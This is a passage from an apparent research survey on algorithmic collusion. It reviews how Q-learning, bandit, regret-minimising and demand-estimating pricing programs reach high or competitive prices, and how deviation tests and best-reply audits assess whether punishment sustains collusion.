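Den Boer and colleagues argue that even algorithms that can learn to collude quickly may not lead to collusion, because firms must first choose to use them, and each firm's best choice depends on its rival's. A firm will avoid an algorithm that loses money while it learns or that a rival can exploit with a different algorithm.

How much a firm loses by waiting depends on how much it values future profit. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, at the usual discount factor of δ = 0.95, at least 99.9% of a firm's total discounted profit comes from the first 165 rounds. Q-learning prices at random in more than 164 of those rounds, so collusion adds practically nothing to the discounted profit the algorithm is supposed to maximise.

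This version of the argument assumes an unrealistically impatient firm. With hourly rounds and an interest rate of 5% a year, the same calculation gives a horizon of about 1.5 million rounds. Even so, collusion that begins after 850,000 rounds, or 97 years, is almost worthless to the firm, because less than 1% of the present value of constant profits comes after that point. Collusion that begins after 50,000 rounds, or 5.7 years, could be worth waiting for, because about 76% of the present value comes later.

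To test whether a rival could exploit Q-learning, den Boer and colleagues paired it with Exp3, a standard algorithm that keeps no record of its rival's prices. Exp3 raises the probability of choosing prices that have earned well, and has a proven limit on its regret relative to the best fixed price. The table gives the firm's profit gain, calculated from discounted profit over the whole run, at δ = 0.9999.

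| | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses Exp3** | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| **Firm uses Q-learning** | 0.26 | 0.49 |

A firm earns more with Exp3 than with Q-learning, whichever its rival uses. Yet both firms would earn more if both used Q-learning, so the choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma much like the choice of price. The runs lasted about 84,500 rounds, and Q-learning was still setting prices at random 71% of the time when they ended. The table therefore shows how much profit a firm loses by using Q-learning while it is still learning. It doesn't show that Exp3 could exploit a fully trained Q-learning program.

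When Hettich's DQN played Q-learning for 100,000 rounds, DQN earned more than the monopoly profit and Q-learning earned about the Nash profit. After a million rounds, Q-learning had caught up and both firms colluded. Grondin and colleagues gave two Q-learning programs different exploration schedules and found that the one that explored for longer earned more, because it could still adapt after its rival had settled on a strategy.

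Frick answers that his experiment begins after both firms have committed to learning algorithms. He credits den Boer and colleagues with showing that firms will make this commitment if they are patient or the algorithms learn fast enough. In their 2022 results, however, greater patience increased Q-learning's disadvantage against Exp3. Faster learning is the more promising answer because it gives a rival less time to take advantage, but Frick did not test SAC against Exp3 or any other alternative.

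The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in *Management Science*, keeps the objection. It adds that the simulated firms also start at the same moment with the same settings and price lists, which suggests that real firms would need an explicit agreement to do the same. Den Boer and colleagues do think a practical colluding algorithm is possible, but it would have to recognise whether its rival will keep prices high, and compete if not. Den Boer has helped to design two such algorithms, though both search for collusion by design.

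## Why do some learning rules raise prices while others stay competitive?

Programs with no memory of past prices cannot threaten a rival, yet pairs of them settle on high prices under some learning rules and on the Nash price under others. The outcome depends mostly on whether a program learns how much a lower price would earn while its rival is charging a high one.

### Learning only from the price charged

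Most Q-learning programs update one estimate per round, for the price they charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared this with a rule that they call synchronous updating. Under this rule, the program also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and updates all its estimates at once. To calculate these counterfactual profits exactly, it has to see the rival's price and know the demand function. ("Synchronous" here has nothing to do with whether firms change their prices at the same moment, which is what Conjeaud and colleagues study.)

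The two-price game shows why the learning rule matters. If both firms charge the high price of 1.925, each earns 0.337. If both charge the low price of 1.473, each earns 0.223. If their prices differ, the firm with the low price earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118. A myopic program without memory needs only one profit estimate for each price. In this example, it charges the price with the higher estimate, then moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the profit it earns. Suppose both programs currently estimate 0.337 for the high price and 0.300 for the low price, and they last charged the low price at the same time.

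If the two programs update only their profit estimate for the price they charge, both charge 1.925 and earn 0.337, and their estimate for the other price stays at 0.300. Undercutting would earn 0.368, but neither program ever tries it, so the high price is permanent.

With counterfactuals, each round in which the rival charges 1.925 moves the estimate for the low price towards 0.368. The estimate rises to 0.307, then 0.313, and after eight rounds it is 0.339. Both programs then cut their prices. The estimates fall towards 0.223 for the low price and 0.118 for the high one, so the low price keeps the higher estimate. The starting estimates don't affect the final outcome, because the low price earns more whatever the rival charges.

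Asker and colleagues tested both rules in a market with identical products and a unit cost of 2. Customers would pay up to 10, so the monopoly price was 10. When myopic programs updated only their profit estimate for the price they had charged, prices settled at a median of 8.34 across 100 runs and never below 5.06. When the programs also updated their estimates for the other prices, using the exact profit each would have earned, every run reached 2.13, a Nash equilibrium price on the grid of allowed prices, after about 105 rounds.

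*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) proves a more general version. If myopic programs calculate counterfactuals exactly and their prices stop changing, those prices are a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, whatever the form of demand. If the programs update only their estimate for the price they charged, and their starting estimates vary enough, their prices can settle anywhere on the grid. The proof does not establish whether the prices of programs with counterfactuals always stop changing, though they did in the simulations.

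Random experimentation was a poor substitute for counterfactuals. Asker and colleagues tested programs that update only their estimate for the price they charged, letting them experiment at a declining rate for 10,000 rounds. Even with the heaviest exploration, when 40% of prices were still random at the end, the median price was 4.15. Adding firms did more to lower prices. The share of runs ending above the Nash price was 72% with three firms, 20% with four and 0.1% with ten.

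A little economic knowledge also lowered prices substantially. Suppose a program is given only the fact that raising its price cannot increase its sales. If it sold one unit at a price of 5, it could have earned at most 6 by charging 8, so it lowers any estimate for 8 that exceeds 6. This rule requires neither the rival's price nor a demand function, and it cut the median price to 2.13, although some runs stopped as high as 3.84. Asker and colleagues argue that even a shopkeeper reasons this way, so real pricing software probably lies between the two extremes.

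The guarantee fails once programs value future profit. These are the median prices for two firms:

| Estimates updated each round | Myopic, no memory | δ = 0.95, sees last round's prices |
|---|---|---|
| **Charged price only** | 8.34 | 10.00 |
| **Charged price, plus limits from downward-sloping demand** | 2.13 | 7.50 |
| **All prices, exactly** | 2.13 | 6.25 |
| *Highest Nash price on the grid* | *2.13* | *2.51* |

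A patient program can calculate what an undercut would earn in the current round, but to estimate what would follow, it relies on the stored value of a state it no longer visits. In the two-price game at δ = 0.95, charging the high price forever is worth 6.74. The program will not undercut if the stored value of the state after an undercut is below 6.71, so an error of half a percent is enough to keep the price high. The low stored value may reflect a punishment the rival would carry out, or it may be left over from the starting table.

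High prices don't depend mainly on patience when programs update only their estimate for the price they charged. Programs that saw last round's prices but had a discount factor of zero, and so ignored future profits, still settled at a median price of 8.75. The update rule also affected collusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), where Q-learning programs in first-price auctions colluded less when they calculated the payoff of every possible bid.

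### Errors that move together

A program that occasionally charges 1.473 against a rival's 1.925 will see the profit of 0.368, so it is surprising that experiments help so little. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains why this isn't enough, using Q-learning programs that have no memory of past prices and experiment at a constant rate ε.

Suppose both programs favour the high price and ε is 10%. Each charges the low price in 5% of rounds, and its estimate for that price slowly rises. Eventually one program starts to undercut. The other now earns only 0.118 at the high price, so it soon switches as well. Both then earn 0.223 at the low price, and their estimates for it fall fast. Their estimates for the high price barely change, because each program now charges it in only 5% of rounds, so those estimates still reflect the time when both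 firms priced high. Before long the high price has the higher estimate again, and both programs return to it.

The programs experiment independently, but their estimates rise and fall together because each one's profit depends on what both do. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Each program ends up comparing its profit when both prices are high with its profit when both are low.

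To analyse the cycle, they replaced the random updates with their average effect, which gives a system of differential equations. Their game is a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each hold $2 and can put it into a shared pool that grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, before they split it equally. If both programs start with the same estimates, everything depends on whether ε is below

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}.$$

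At or above this threshold, the programs always end up defecting. Below it, they also have a second resting point, where the two estimates are equal and the programs favour cooperation at least half of the time. Their starting estimates determine which resting point they reach. At g = 1.8 the threshold is 67%, far more exploration than anyone uses in practice. (One passage in the paper reverses the condition, but the proposition and the simulations support this version.) The same equations give a threshold of about 39% for the two-price game. At ε = 10%, the programs would favour the high price 98% of the time.

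The cycle depends on the program learning much faster about the price it favours than about the other one. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that a program that learns about all its actions at the same speed will learn a dominant action if the game has one. This holds whatever algorithms its rivals use, as long as the rivals keep trying all their actions occasionally. Counterfactual updating makes the learning speeds equal, which connects their theorem to the experiments of Asker and colleagues.

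Coupling may be less robust than the equations imply. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, points out that Q-learning programs can also get stuck at the uncooperative outcome. To leave it, both must try cooperating at about the same time, which is harder when random shocks hit each firm's profit separately. Compte then let each firm add a fixed bonus to the cooperative action and choose the bonus that maximised its own long-run profit. Firms often gained from a positive bonus because it kept them out of long uncooperative phases. A firm that tunes its software only for its own profit could therefore make collusion more stable.

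### Experiments at the same moment

Coupling links the programs' estimates even when they experiment independently. Their experiments can also coincide, as Hansen, Misra and Pai showed in 2021 for a bandit algorithm called upper confidence bound (UCB). A bandit algorithm learns only the profit from the price it chose. In each round, UCB adds a bonus to each price's average profit so far and picks the price with the highest total. The bonus is larger for prices it has rarely tried. The basic version involves no randomness.

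Two copies of UCB in the two-price game soon start making identical choices. Each begins by trying both prices once. If one firm starts high and the other low, after two rounds each has earned 0.118 from the high price and 0.368 from the low one. Their records now match, so they choose the same price in every later round. From then on, the high price always earns 0.337 and the low price 0.223. The early profit of 0.368 counts for less and less in the low price's average, and both programs come to estimate a higher profit for the high price.

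*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Durmann, Oberlechner and Bichler, 2026) reports that Hansen and colleagues found high prices only when the random noise in profits was small enough. It also cites 2024 work by Douglas and colleagues, in which deterministic bandit algorithms always learned to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and randomised ones never did. The result for randomised algorithms is hard to reconcile with spontaneous coupling, since the programs in that model also experiment at random. Starting estimates may explain part of the difference, because coupling occurs only from some of them.

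### Demand estimates that leave out the rival

Many firms estimate a demand curve from their own past prices and sales instead of using this kind of trial and error. They charge the price that maximises profit on that curve and re-estimate it as new sales come in. This method does calculate the profits that other prices would have earned, but from a model that may be wrong. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies what happens when the model omits the rival's price.

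Suppose a firm charging p against a rival charging r sells 1 − p + 0.4r units, and costs are zero. The Nash price is 0.625 and the monopoly price 0.833. The firm fits a straight line to its own prices and sales. With enough data, the slope it finds is

$$-1 + 0.4\,\frac{\text{Cov}(p,r)}{\text{Var}(p)}.$$

If the two firms' prices have moved independently, the covariance is zero and the slope is correct. If they have always moved together, the estimated slope is −0.6. The firm lost few customers when it raised its price because its rival raised its price too, but it doesn't account for this. It then fits the line 1 − 0.6p and charges 0.833, which is the monopoly price.

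Baek and colleagues showed that the pricing rule itself can make firms' prices move together, whereas earlier work relied on an outside cause. In their model, firms with linear demand first charge independent random prices and then optimise. If their average prices in the first phase were similar and on the same side of the Nash price, their optimised prices all move in the same direction relative to those averages. This creates a positive correlation between prices in the sales records, and further rounds of optimising preserve it. As the number of rounds grows, prices converge to a level above the Nash price.

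With two firms, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of starting averages meet this condition. If both firms start from the same average and experiment only slightly, that average persists when it lies between the Nash price and the monopoly price. If it is above the monopoly price, or even below the Nash price, the firms end up charging the monopoly price.

Baek and colleagues also ran simulations with demand estimates from the Boston rental market. Prices again rose above the competitive level, with different products, logit demand and a limited number of rounds. But Baek and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which firms kept making small, independent price changes, and their prices converged to the Nash price unless something else linked the firms. Continuing to experiment with prices may therefore work better for a firm that estimates demand than for the Q-learning programs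 of Asker and colleagues.

Prices can also be high when each firm's learning rule accounts for its rival. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), collusive outcomes arise between two myopic firms that each fit simple models of how the other sets its price.

### What theorems establish about learners with memory

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learning programs that see last round's prices can reach a policy that punishes price cuts. Their first theorem covers programs that never experiment, start by always charging the low price, and have fairly optimistic starting values. In the two-price game, learning then goes through three stages:

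1. Both programs charge the low price and earn 0.223 per round. Their value for the low price falls until the high price looks better after a round in which both priced low.
2. They now alternate, with both charging high in one round and low in the next. The value of the low price after a round of high prices keeps falling.
3. Once it drops below the value of the high price, both programs stay high for good.

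The final policy is win-stay, lose-shift. If one firm undercuts, both charge the low price for one round and then return to the high one. In the two-price game, this policy can be a fixed point of the learning rule if the discount factor δ is above about 0.27.

The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. At δ = 0.95, the starting value of the high price must be between 4.46 and 5.57 after a round in which both priced low, and between 5.57 and 6.74 after one in which both priced high. Calvano and colleagues' starting table has 4.55 in both cells, which is below the second range, so the theorem does not cover it.

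More importantly, the two programs share a single table. Without experiments they always charge the same price, so neither undercuts the other during training. The policy punishes undercutting only because the starting table favoured the low price everywhere and training never updated that part. A second theorem adds random experiments, so undercutting does occur, and shows that the programs still reach win-stay, lose-shift if they learn slowly enough. However, they still share a table, whereas two competing firms would each have their own. In den Boer and colleagues' simulations with separate tables, fewer than half of the pairs learned a punishing strategy.

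Other theoretical work examines where learning can stop, which is easier than showing where it will stop. According to Banchio and Mantegazza, a 2023 model by Possnig characterises the repeated-game strategies that actor-critic programs can learn when they observe their rivals' past behaviour. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), also without experiments, links the points at which a Q-learning table stops changing to the value of the repeated pricing game.

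### External regret and swap regret

Computer scientists approach the problem from the other side and look for learning rules that guarantee competition. They usually judge a rule by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by doing something else. Let π_t(p) be the profit the firm would have earned in round t at price p, given what its rival charged, and let p_t be the price it did charge. External regret compares the firm's total profit with that of the best single price:

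$$R_{ext}(T) = \max_{p}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\pi_t(p)-\pi_t(p_t)\right].$$

Swap regret allows a different replacement for each price. A function φ might, for instance, turn every 8 into a 7 and leave all other prices alone:

$$R_{swap}(T) = \max_{\varphi}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\pi_t(\varphi(p_t))-\pi_t(p_t)\right].$$

Internal regret is similar but allows only one such replacement. An algorithm has no regret of a given kind if that regret per round falls to zero or below as T grows.

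In the two-price game, even the weaker standard is enough to rule out sustained high prices. The low price always earns at least 0.031 more than the high price, so a program that keeps charging the high price in a fixed share of rounds builds up external regret. With more prices, the weaker standard is not enough. Suppose one customer per round buys from the cheaper firm at any price up to 8, costs are zero, and firms set prices in steps of 0.01. Both firms follow the same schedule, charging 1 in half of the rounds, 2 in a quarter, 4 in an eighth and 8 in the remaining eighth. They split the sale every round, so each earns 1.25 per round on average.

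No fixed price would earn more than the schedule. A firm that always charged 7.99 would win the customer only when its rival charged 8, and would earn about 1.00 per round on average. Always charging 3.99, 1.99 or 0.99 would earn about the same. Both firms therefore have no external regret, although the average price is 2.50 and the Nash price is close to zero. But if one firm had charged 0.01 less than scheduled in every round, it would have won every customer and earned 2.49 per round, so its swap regret is about 1.24 per round.

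Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, proved a similar result for logit demand when customers must buy something. With a unit cost of 1 and the usual differentiation of 0.25, the Nash price in that market is 1.50, but there are external-regret minimisers that reach arbitrarily high prices when they play each other. The theorem shows only that such algorithms exist. When Nisan and Zerah simulated two standard external-regret minimisers, multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader, both converged to the Nash price.

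### Learning rules that provably compete

Those two algorithms are both mean-based, a property that external regret doesn't capture. A mean-based algorithm almost never chooses a price if another price would have earned clearly more on average over all past rounds. Durmann and colleagues proved that when all firms use mean-based algorithms, the share of rounds in which they charge prices outside a certain set goes to zero. Each price in this set is a best reply to some belief under which rivals also charge only prices in the set. For identical firms with linear demand or standard Bertrand demand, the set consists of Nash prices or of two neighbouring prices close to them.

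This holds even for a bandit algorithm such as Exp3, which divides the profit it earns by the probability of choosing that price. If it charges 1.473 in 5% of rounds and earns 0.368 each time, it counts the profit as 7.36 in those rounds and as zero in the others, which averages to 0.368. It therefore learns about rare and common prices at the same average speed, which prevents coupling.

Durmann and colleagues also simulated algorithms that the theorem does not cover. They paired UCB, ε-greedy, Thompson sampling (which draws prices according to how likely each is to be the best) and a faster version of Exp3 for 250,000 rounds in five markets, two of them with logit demand. Prices stayed high only when UCB played itself, and even then they varied a lot between runs. When UCB played any other algorithm, prices ended at or near the Nash price. UCB's prices were much lower with more than three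 sellers.

They conclude that fears of algorithmic collusion are often exaggerated, and the evidence supports that conclusion for this family of algorithms. But the theorem concerns long-run behavior, and they considered the mean-based version of Exp3 impractical because it learned so slowly.

Nisan and Zerah extended the guarantee to a larger class of algorithms, which they call domination-avoiding. These algorithms almost never charge an empirically dominated price, meaning one that some other price would have out-earned in nearly every past round. The class includes all mean-based algorithms and all algorithms with no internal or swap regret. It also includes versions that keep a separate copy of the algorithm for each possible pair of prices in the last round, so memory alone doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

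The proof eliminates prices step by step. In the usual logit market, no firm can charge more than 1.97. The best reply to 1.97 is about 1.68, and the best reply to any lower price is lower still. Charging more than 1.68 therefore earns less than charging 1.68, whatever the rival does, and both programs learn to stop doing it. Once neither charges more than 1.68, the same argument rules out everything above 1.56, then above 1.51, then above 1.49. These upper bounds converge to the Nash price of 1.473, and a matching argument eliminates the prices below it.

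Nisan and Zerah show that when prices are limited to a grid, both programs end up within two price steps of the Nash price in almost every round. With the usual fifteen prices, this guarantee still allows both firms to charge 1.544, which gives a profit gain of 0.25. A finer grid makes the guarantee tighter.

Q-learning is outside the class of algorithms that avoid dominated prices. Nisan and Zerah attribute this to its concern for future profit, since a patient program may give up profit now to avoid low prices later. That explains the behavior of Calvano and colleagues' programs, but not that of Asker and colleagues' myopic programs, which ignored future profit and still settled on dominated prices. A program can also settle on a dominated price because it never learns what the better price would earn. The theorems do not resolve the conflicting simulation results for PPO and SAC, since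 neither algorithm is known to avoid dominated prices.

### A competitive algorithm facing a fixed price

All these guarantees assume that both firms use a suitable algorithm. If only one does, prices can still be high, even when the other firm's rule ignores everything its rival does.

Suppose firm A uses any algorithm with no external regret in the usual logit market, and firm B charges 1.64 in every round. Against a fixed price, firm A's algorithm will find the best reply, which is about 1.545. The two firms compare with the Nash outcome as follows:

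| | Price | Profit per round | Profit at the Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm A (learns)** | 1.545 | 0.295 | 0.223 |
| **Firm B (fixed price)** | 1.64 | 0.237 | 0.223 |

Both firms earn more than they would under ordinary competition, with an average profit gain of 0.38. Firm B makes no threat, because its price never changes. Firm A, like a competitive firm, charges the best reply to its rival's price. Firm B's price is not a best reply in a single round, since firm B could earn more for a while by undercutting. But firm A would then learn to charge less too, and firm B would lose what it had gained.

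According to Baek and colleagues, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed in 2025 that prices end up above the competitive level whenever firm A commits to a no-regret algorithm and firm B then chooses a rule that does nearly as well as possible against it. Firm B therefore has a reason to set a high price without any agreement, as long as it knows or can guess how firm A learns.

This makes it hard to call any single algorithm safe. A no-swap-regret algorithm leads to competitive prices against another of its kind, but it will also follow a rival's fixed price upwards, so the guarantee of competitive prices depends on both firms' algorithms. It is also harder to say which firm is at fault, since firm A's algorithm would pass a test for regret while firm B's would not. Durmann and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hartline, who argues that some supracompetitive outcomes are better described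 as non-competitive behaviour by one firm than as collusion between two.

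## Are the high prices enforced by punishment?

A program that sees last round's prices can in principle keep prices high by punishing a rival that undercuts it. Calvano and colleagues concluded in 2020 that their Q-learning programs had learned to do this. Their main evidence was a deviation test, and researchers have disagreed ever since about what it proves.

### The deviation test

Frick later used the same kind of test on his SAC programs. The researcher freezes both trained policies, lets prices settle and forces one program to make its most profitable one-round price cut. That program then returns to its policy, and the researcher compares its discounted profit with what it would have earned without the cut.

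When both firms charged the same price, it was most often 1.78. When one firm cut its price, the other dropped to about 1.54 in the next round, regardless of the size of the cut. The firm that made the cut also priced low, on average just above its rival. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. Cutting the price reduced the firm's discounted profit by 3–4% and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Cuts lasting five rounds produced a similar pattern.

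Calvano and colleagues gave several reasons for calling this response punishment. Programs without memory or patience, for which punishment cannot work, priced close to the competitive level. Across learning settings, profit gains were higher where the rival responded more harshly, with a correlation of 0.76. After a small forced price cut, both programs also lowered their prices further before raising them, which Calvano and colleagues argued would not happen if the system were simply drifting back to its resting point.

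They compare the response to a stick-and-carrot strategy, in which firms briefly charge low prices and then cooperate again. None of their programs learned the grim trigger strategy. Random experiments would soon have set it off and left both firms stuck at low prices.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

In 2023, Calvano and colleagues tried to separate genuine collusion, which punishment sustains, from spurious collusion, in which the programs miss a chance to earn more. They used a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1, customers who would pay up to 2, and fifteen possible prices. One group of programs explored by choosing prices at random, less and less often over time. The other group never chose prices at random, but inflated starting estimates led them to try every price.

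Without memory, the programs that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest permitted price above cost, while those with inflated starting estimates settled much higher. With memory, the programs with inflated estimates charged high prices even when they gave almost no weight to future profit, so the threat of a price war cannot have been the reason. The programs that explored at random charged high prices only when they were patient, and then they earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit. Deviation tests found punishment in these patient programs, but not in the programs with inflated estimates that had no memory or no patience.

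On this evidence, high prices learned through random exploration, as in the 2020 experiment, can be genuine collusion. But Calvano and colleagues attribute the high prices in Waltman and Kaymak's earlier study to exploration that faded too fast for the programs to learn properly.

The paper's own exploration schedule raises a similar question, because exploration faded a hundred times faster than in the main 2020 experiment. At that rate, a program without memory would still make about 170 random visits to each of its 15 cells, but a program with memory has 3,375 cells and would visit each less than once on average. The paper gives only one schedule, and if it applied to both kinds of program, those with memory had barely explored most of their tables. In that case, the claim that they had learned to punish depends heavily on the deviation test.

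### Doubts about the test

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that programs respond to a price rise much as they do to a price cut, by starting a price war. This is odd behaviour for a cartel, because a price rise gives the other firm no harm to retaliate against. If two firms charge 1.775 and one raises its price to 1.925, the other's profit increases from 0.322 to 0.396. Epivent and Lambin also found that programs can settle on outcomes worse than the Nash outcome and punish moves away from those too.

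Calvano and colleagues replied to a 2022 version of that work, arguing that the collusion is genuine because even a grim trigger punishes price rises. They found it puzzling, though, that programs would learn this by trial and error. Their reply is correct as a point of theory, but it means that a price war after a cut is not by itself evidence of a rule that specifically punishes undercutting.

High prices may also come from too little exploration. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied algorithms that operate batteries and quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. The paper showed that imperfect exploration could explain this without sophisticated strategies. According to den Boer and colleagues, Abada and Lambin also criticised using one-round price cuts as evidence of punishment, and their later work with Tchakarov found that more sophisticated algorithms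 moved towards competitive prices.

The 2020 results seem to contradict this explanation, since more exploration usually went with higher profits and more best-reply behaviour. But the timing of exploration matters, because Q-learning programs explore mostly while the rival is also pricing at random. They can try every price many times and still learn little about how the trained rival would respond.

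The pattern in the deviation test can arise even when one firm could easily earn more by changing its strategy. den Boer and colleagues constructed an example in the two-price game, with prices of 1.925 and 1.473. Both firms charge the high price except after a round in which firm A undercut firm B. If the researcher forces firm A to undercut, both firms charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one. Firm A gains 0.030 from the cut and loses 0.115 in the following round, so the cut isn't profitable if δ is above 0.27. Firm B, however, could earn more by undercutting in every round, because firm A doesn't respond to firm B's cuts.

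Although this looks exactly like successful punishment, firm A never reacts when firm B undercuts it. Firm B could therefore undercut in every round and earn 0.368 instead of 0.337. Repeating the test on firm B would reveal this in the example, but with more prices and longer deviations, a researcher can easily miss one that is profitable. Den Boer and colleagues recommend also testing permanent price changes and counting how many individual runs meet a formal definition of punishment, instead of relying on average price paths.

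In their own simulations of the two-price game, both firms ended up charging the high price about 75% of the time, but only 46% of runs ended in an equilibrium with punishment, so much of the high pricing must have had another cause. The 2026 version of their paper accepts that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but only on time scales that do not matter to the firm.

Another way to test a punishment rule is to pair the program that learned it with a new rival. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained Q-learning programs in the logit market with twenty prices, then froze the policies and paired programs from separate runs. Even when the runs differed only in their random seed, collusion broke down and prices fell to around the Nash level. Longer play between the frozen programs did not restore it. If the programs continued to learn, collusion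 returned, but only after many rounds. Eschenbaum and colleagues call this overfitting, because each policy sustains collusion only with the rival it trained against.

Collusion carried over better to a new partner when each program's only input was its own last price. Such a program cannot respond to a rival's price cut in the next round because it has no information about the cut. The collusion that survived a change of partner therefore could not rely on punishing the rival.

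Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, describes a related mechanism called self-punishment, in which programs learn reward-punishment schemes that do not depend on the rival's actions. Self-punishment exposes a weakness in the deviation test. After the forced price cut, the firm returns to its learned policy, which may itself set low prices for a while. The test counts the resulting loss as a cost of undercutting, although the firm could have avoided part of it by choosing better prices afterwards.

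### An audit of 1,024 trained pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, applied several of these tests to the same frozen programs. They trained 1,024 pairs for two million rounds each in the logit market with fifteen prices. The average price was about 1.775, which is 0.668 on the price index introduced earlier (their "collusion index").

The first test reproduced the 2020 result of Calvano and colleagues. After one firm was forced to cut its price for one round, its rival lowered its own price in 99% of pairs, and both firms returned to their old prices or price cycle in 98%. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92%. On average, the firm that cut its price gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 later. The net loss is about 2.7% of the discounted profit from charging 1.775 forever, close to the 3–4% that Calvano and colleagues reported.

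Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then looked for the best deviation of any length. Because the partner is frozen, it is possible to calculate the best reply exactly. Let σ(s) be the price that the partner charges after last round's prices s. The most that the firm can earn from that point on is

$$V(s) = \max_{p}\left[\pi(p,\sigma(s)) + \delta\,V(p,\sigma(s))\right].$$

The first term is this round's profit. The second is the discounted value of the next state, which consists of the two prices just charged. Solving the equation for all 225 states gives the best plan, taking the partner's reactions into account.

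On average, the best plan earned 17.5% more than the program's own policy. The median gain was 16.2% and the largest was 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were playing an exact best reply, and both programs were doing so in only one pair.

A gain of 17.5% is more than simple undercutting would usually bring. If both firms charge 1.775, the best undercut raises one firm's profit from 0.322 to about 0.353 per round, a gain of only about 10% even if its partner never reacts. When the two prices are unequal, the higher-priced firm can gain more by undercutting. But many of the best plans probably also steer the partner into states in which it charges more than usual. To find such a plan, a firm would need to know its partner's whole table or experiment for a long time against a partner that had stopped learning.

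Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion lasts because the programs never try the deviations that would be profitable. Their explanation is convincing for programs that have finished training, but they understate how much one-round deviations matter during training. A program that tries a random price normally returns to the price it ranks highest in the next round, so each experiment is a one-round deviation. The partner's response makes these experiments unprofitable, which may help keep prices high while the programs are still learning.

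### Why prices return after any disturbance

Two frozen programs with a one-round memory always do the same thing after the same pair of prices. Because only 225 pairs of prices are possible, their prices must eventually become constant or repeat in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs (89%), every starting state led to the same final prices, so these programs would return to those prices after any disturbance, including a price rise. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one firm up to the monopoly price, the other firm cut its price in 94% of pairs of programs, to about 1.51.

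Calvano and colleagues found almost the same thing in 2020. In 92% of their sessions, prices returned to their usual levels from every state, which they took as evidence that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. In the session they mapped in detail, prices from every state other than the usual one first moved towards the low end of the grid, then climbed. A pattern like this would explain both the overshooting after small cuts and the price wars after price rises, even if the programs had no rule aimed at undercutting.

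To find out how much of the return comes from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test with 1,024 pairs of programs whose tables they filled with random values.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of separate final outcomes per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states leading to the dominant outcome | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Exact return after a forced price cut | 99.2% | 70.4% |
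| Average rounds until return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Returns that end at a price index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Even untrained programs returned to their old prices 70% of the time, so a return is weak evidence of punishment. Trained programs returned faster and more reliably, and more often to high prices.

But a return to the high price from every state is not evidence against punishment either. Win-stay, lose-shift returns to the high price from all four states of the two-price game, yet it is an equilibrium with punishment when firms are patient enough. The best-reply calculation is therefore the stronger evidence against deterrence.

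### Scripted rivals and hand-built rules

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested each trained program against a scripted rival playing the grim trigger, with both firms starting at a cooperative price. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs undercut this rival and set off permanently low prices. Against a set of nine scripted rivals, the average price index fell to 0.155.

These programs failed to sustain cooperation with a partner that was ready to cooperate, but that does not show whether they would punish a rival. A frozen program with a one-round memory cannot distinguish a grim trigger from any other rival that has charged the same prices. It follows its table from whatever state the test starts in, which may be far from the prices it settled on in training.

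The programs' reactions to different rival prices also had little relation to the best single-round replies, with rank correlations that averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. This is not strong evidence against punishment, because a program that charged the Nash price after any departure from the usual prices would not follow the best single-round replies either.

The tables were large enough to hold a clear punishment rule, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed by filling in two by hand. In the first, the program charged the Nash price whenever its rival's last price was below a threshold, and a cooperative price otherwise. The second used the same threshold but, once triggered, stayed at the Nash price for good, using its own last price to tell that punishment had begun. Against a rival that undercut for five rounds and then stopped, the first program punished for exactly five rounds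 and then cooperated again, while the second never returned to cooperating. Q-learning could have arrived at rules like these, but the tables it produced showed no such order.

### New partners and finer price grids

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso randomly matched frozen programs from different runs, the average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, equivalent to a price of about 1.53. They tried 2,000 matches and averaged over all 225 starting states. In 7.4% of matches, prices ended below the Nash price. The index was about the same (0.138) when the matched programs had previously settled on the same price, because each program's responses to other prices suited only its old partner.

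They attribute this to fading exploration. As random pricing becomes rare, the programs keep revisiting a small group of states and stop updating the rest of the table. If so, a finer grid should weaken coordination, because the same amount of training has to cover more cells. They tested this with 1,024 pairs at each grid size, again training for two million rounds.

| Permitted prices | Cells in each table | Training rounds per cell | Average price index |
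|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

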